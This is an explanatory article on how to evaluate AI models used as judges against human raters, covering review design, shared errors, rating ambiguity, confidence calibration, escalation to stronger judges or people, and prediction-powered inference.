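The reviewer wasn't an outsider, though, and an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, replaced the planned second human reviewer. An author settled the 39 items on which the two disagreed. Using a second AI to find doubtful decisions is risky because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asked three other models to judge 36 of JEV's most confident errors. They gave the same answer as JEV in 104 of 108 cases, compared with about 61 expected if their mistakes were independent. The human raters had been unanimous on only 6 of the 36 items, so in some cases the raters may have been wrong and the models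 right.

A review that isn't blind can favour the AI judge. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two reviewers saw the original label and the reasons two AI models had given for their own verdicts. If the reviewers couldn't agree, a vote settled the label, and the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. A persuasive but wrong explanation could sway the reviewers, and the models' votes could then help confirm the error.

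### Why some agreements need review

Reviewing only the disagreements overstates a judge's accuracy, because corrections can only raise its score. In the example, the judge's accuracy is 88% when measured against the majority's labels. If the 45% success rate holds for all 120 disagreements, 54 verdicts that had been counted as errors are counted as correct, and its accuracy rises to 93.4%. But this figure assumes that the judge and the majority are right in all 880 cases where they agree.

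Suppose the experts also review 100 random agreements and find that the judge and the majority were both wrong on 5. The 880 agreements would then contain about 44 shared errors, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 89%. The interval for that estimate is 14 to 99, so shared errors could outnumber the 66 errors the judge made when it disagreed. Shared errors don't change the comparison between the judge and the majority, since they count equally against both. But measuring the judge's calibration at, say, 95% confidence requires the agreements, which supply most of the cases.

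Including items on which the AI judge and the human raters agree also helps keep the review blind, because experts who know that every item is contested may look for reasons to overturn the obvious answer.

Li and colleagues included only six agreements from HaluEval, so their corrected figure of 0.010 is probably too favourable to GPT-6. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) sampled agreements more thoroughly. Two AI judges graded 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. An author then graded all 252, plus 252 of the agreements, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and weighted each group by its share of the 3,000 answers. The better judge matched the author 91.4% of the time. Those figures imply that it differed from the author on roughly 100 of the disagreements and 150 of the 2,748 agreements, so a review limited to the disagreements would have missed most of its errors.

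### Predicting the spread of ratings

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) defines the target as the share of raters who choose each rating, rather than the majority rating. A judge is then calibrated if, among the comments it calls toxic with 60% probability, 60% of ratings are "toxic". If only 45% of raters choose "toxic" for one of these comments, majority scoring counts a full error, while this method counts an error of 15 percentage points.

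This method can measure departures, but it requires many ratings. With five raters per item, the standard error of the share can be as high as 22 percentage points, so the evaluator has to pool many items. The method tests whether the judge can predict what raters will say, and raters can share the same mistakes.

Some ratings are ambiguous even for a single person. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forcing raters to choose one label with letting them choose every label they find reasonable. Suppose three of ten raters think that only "toxic" fits a comment, two think that only "not toxic" fits, and five accept either. If those five pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, the vote is 7–3 against "toxic". A judge that labels the comment "toxic" is then marked wrong, even though eight of the ten raters find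 that label reasonable.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could mean picking one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by the alternative method. The alternative method measures overall agreement better and removes some false disagreements, but it doesn't test whether the judge or the human raters were right in the disagreements that remain.

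### Outcomes that arrive later

Evaluators can check some verdicts against later outcomes. If an AI judge grades an essay higher than the teachers do, the student's later exam results are evidence about whose grade was more accurate. This test is slow, and the outcome may measure something other than what the judge was grading. Outcomes can also be missing for the disputed cases. For example, an employer that follows its human interviewers never finds out how the applicants they rejected but the AI judge preferred would have performed.

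*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used later outcomes to study disagreement among AI models. Seven models scored 1,946 company earnings calls for qualities such as optimism and clarity, and their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52. Analysts and traders did not disagree more about the calls on which the models disagreed, as they should have if those calls were ambiguous. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the models. The evidence is indirect, since analysts can disagree for many reasons unrelated to a call's wording.

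### Items on which people split

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that AI judges can appear to beat humans on the items people find hardest merely because of how evaluators pick those items. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On summaries of Java code that all three human raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.45, while each rater's agreement with the other two averaged 0.02.

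He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place by holding out one rater, selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and comparing the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater had a lead of 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26. Picking items because certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will agree poorly, so anyone else looks good by comparison. An evaluator can avoid this by using one group of raters to select the items and another to score them.

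Across all items, the judges agreed with human raters less than other people did. For the content of the Java summaries, agreement with the median rating was 0.49 to 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.84 for a held-out human. These results measure only agreement, so they don't show whether the models were wrong when they disagreed with the raters.

A good AI judge should at least be less certain where people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found this pattern in questions about court opinions that three people had also answered. Every model chose "unknown or hard to say" more often when the people split 2–1 than when they all agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

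### Does confidence track human agreement?

The evidence on stated or inferred confidence is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators compared stories and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. When its confidence was 5, the judge agreed with annotators 97.0% of the time if theirs was also 5, and 94.6% of the time if theirs was 4. When its confidence was 2 or 3, the judge agreed with annotators no more often than chance.

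By contrast, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models judging the relevance of search results had average confidence above 95% both when they matched the human label and when they didn't. Boustanifar and Mansouri similarly found that two models agreed no more on the earnings calls where both reported high confidence than on the full set.

Recalibration can help, but the correction may be specific to the task. Li and colleagues fitted a separate correction to JEV's probabilities on each of three benchmarks. On new items, the corrections improved the probabilities on HaluEval but worsened them on JudgeBench and RewardBench. One correction made the probabilities more extreme, and the other two made them less extreme.

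### Passing doubtful cases on

If a judge's confidence carries some information, a system can keep the confident verdicts and pass the rest to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for this with a guarantee based on a target the user chooses, such as 90% agreement with the human majority. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and uses human-labelled items to calculate an upper limit on the share of accepted verdicts that people would reject. For a 90% target, it lowers the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays under 10%.

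Jung and colleagues first had to improve the confidence estimates. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority 72% of the time, and the calibration error of its label probabilities was 22 points. They instead prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. This cut the error to 9.5 points.

They then tested a chain of three models on comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. The chain accepted 56% of the comparisons and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts at 90% confidence reached the target in only 42%. In a separate test on chatbot answers, the comparisons the chain declined were also harder for people. An average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those, compared with 90% on the accepted ones.

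The guarantee covers overall agreement on the accepted cases, so up to a tenth of those verdicts can still disagree with the majority of raters. The method treats all these disagreements as errors. It could lead a system to discard a kind of verdict on which the judge is usually right and the raters are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested a similar rule, in which GPT-6 took over whenever JEV's confidence was too low. On 1,610 new pairs, the rule sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Its weak point was JEV's confident errors. Where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong on 7.9% of pairs when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

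If people review only the AI judge's low-confidence verdicts, they will never see its confident errors. They also won't produce the ratings needed to test its confident disagreements with them. The system should therefore send people a random sample of its confident verdicts too.

### Tests of overall agreement

Some widely used tests measure whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human annotator at a time and compare that person and the AI with the remaining annotators. The AI passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets.

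This test measures overall agreement, so a judge gains nothing from correctly disagreeing with the annotators. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose A, and the AI chooses B. Even if B is right, the AI can't beat the left-out annotator, Carol. She wins if she chooses A and ties if she chooses B.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating per item with the AI's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an allowed margin. Models passed in about half of the setups. This test also rewards agreement with the panel, so it can't show when a model is right to disagree.

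Prediction-powered inference has a different purpose. It combines many AI verdicts with a few human ones to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable:

estimate = average AI verdict on all items + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the items people rated.

Suppose a judge accepts 62% of 10,000 answers. Experts rate a random 200 of them, rejecting 18 that the judge accepted and accepting 6 that it rejected. The experts' acceptance rate in this sample is 12/200, or 6 points, lower than the judge's, so the estimate of the share experts would accept among all 10,000 is 56%. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the experts' ratings alone, so adding the judge's verdicts improves precision about as much as 200 more expert ratings would.

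*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method allows for a biased judge by correcting the average. The correction treats the human ratings as the truth, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that it therefore inherits any flaws in how evaluators collected them. It also uses only the net difference between the experts' ratings and the judge's. If the experts had rejected 12 answers that the judge accepted and accepted 12 that it rejected, the correction would have been zero, despite 24 disagreements across the 200 answers.
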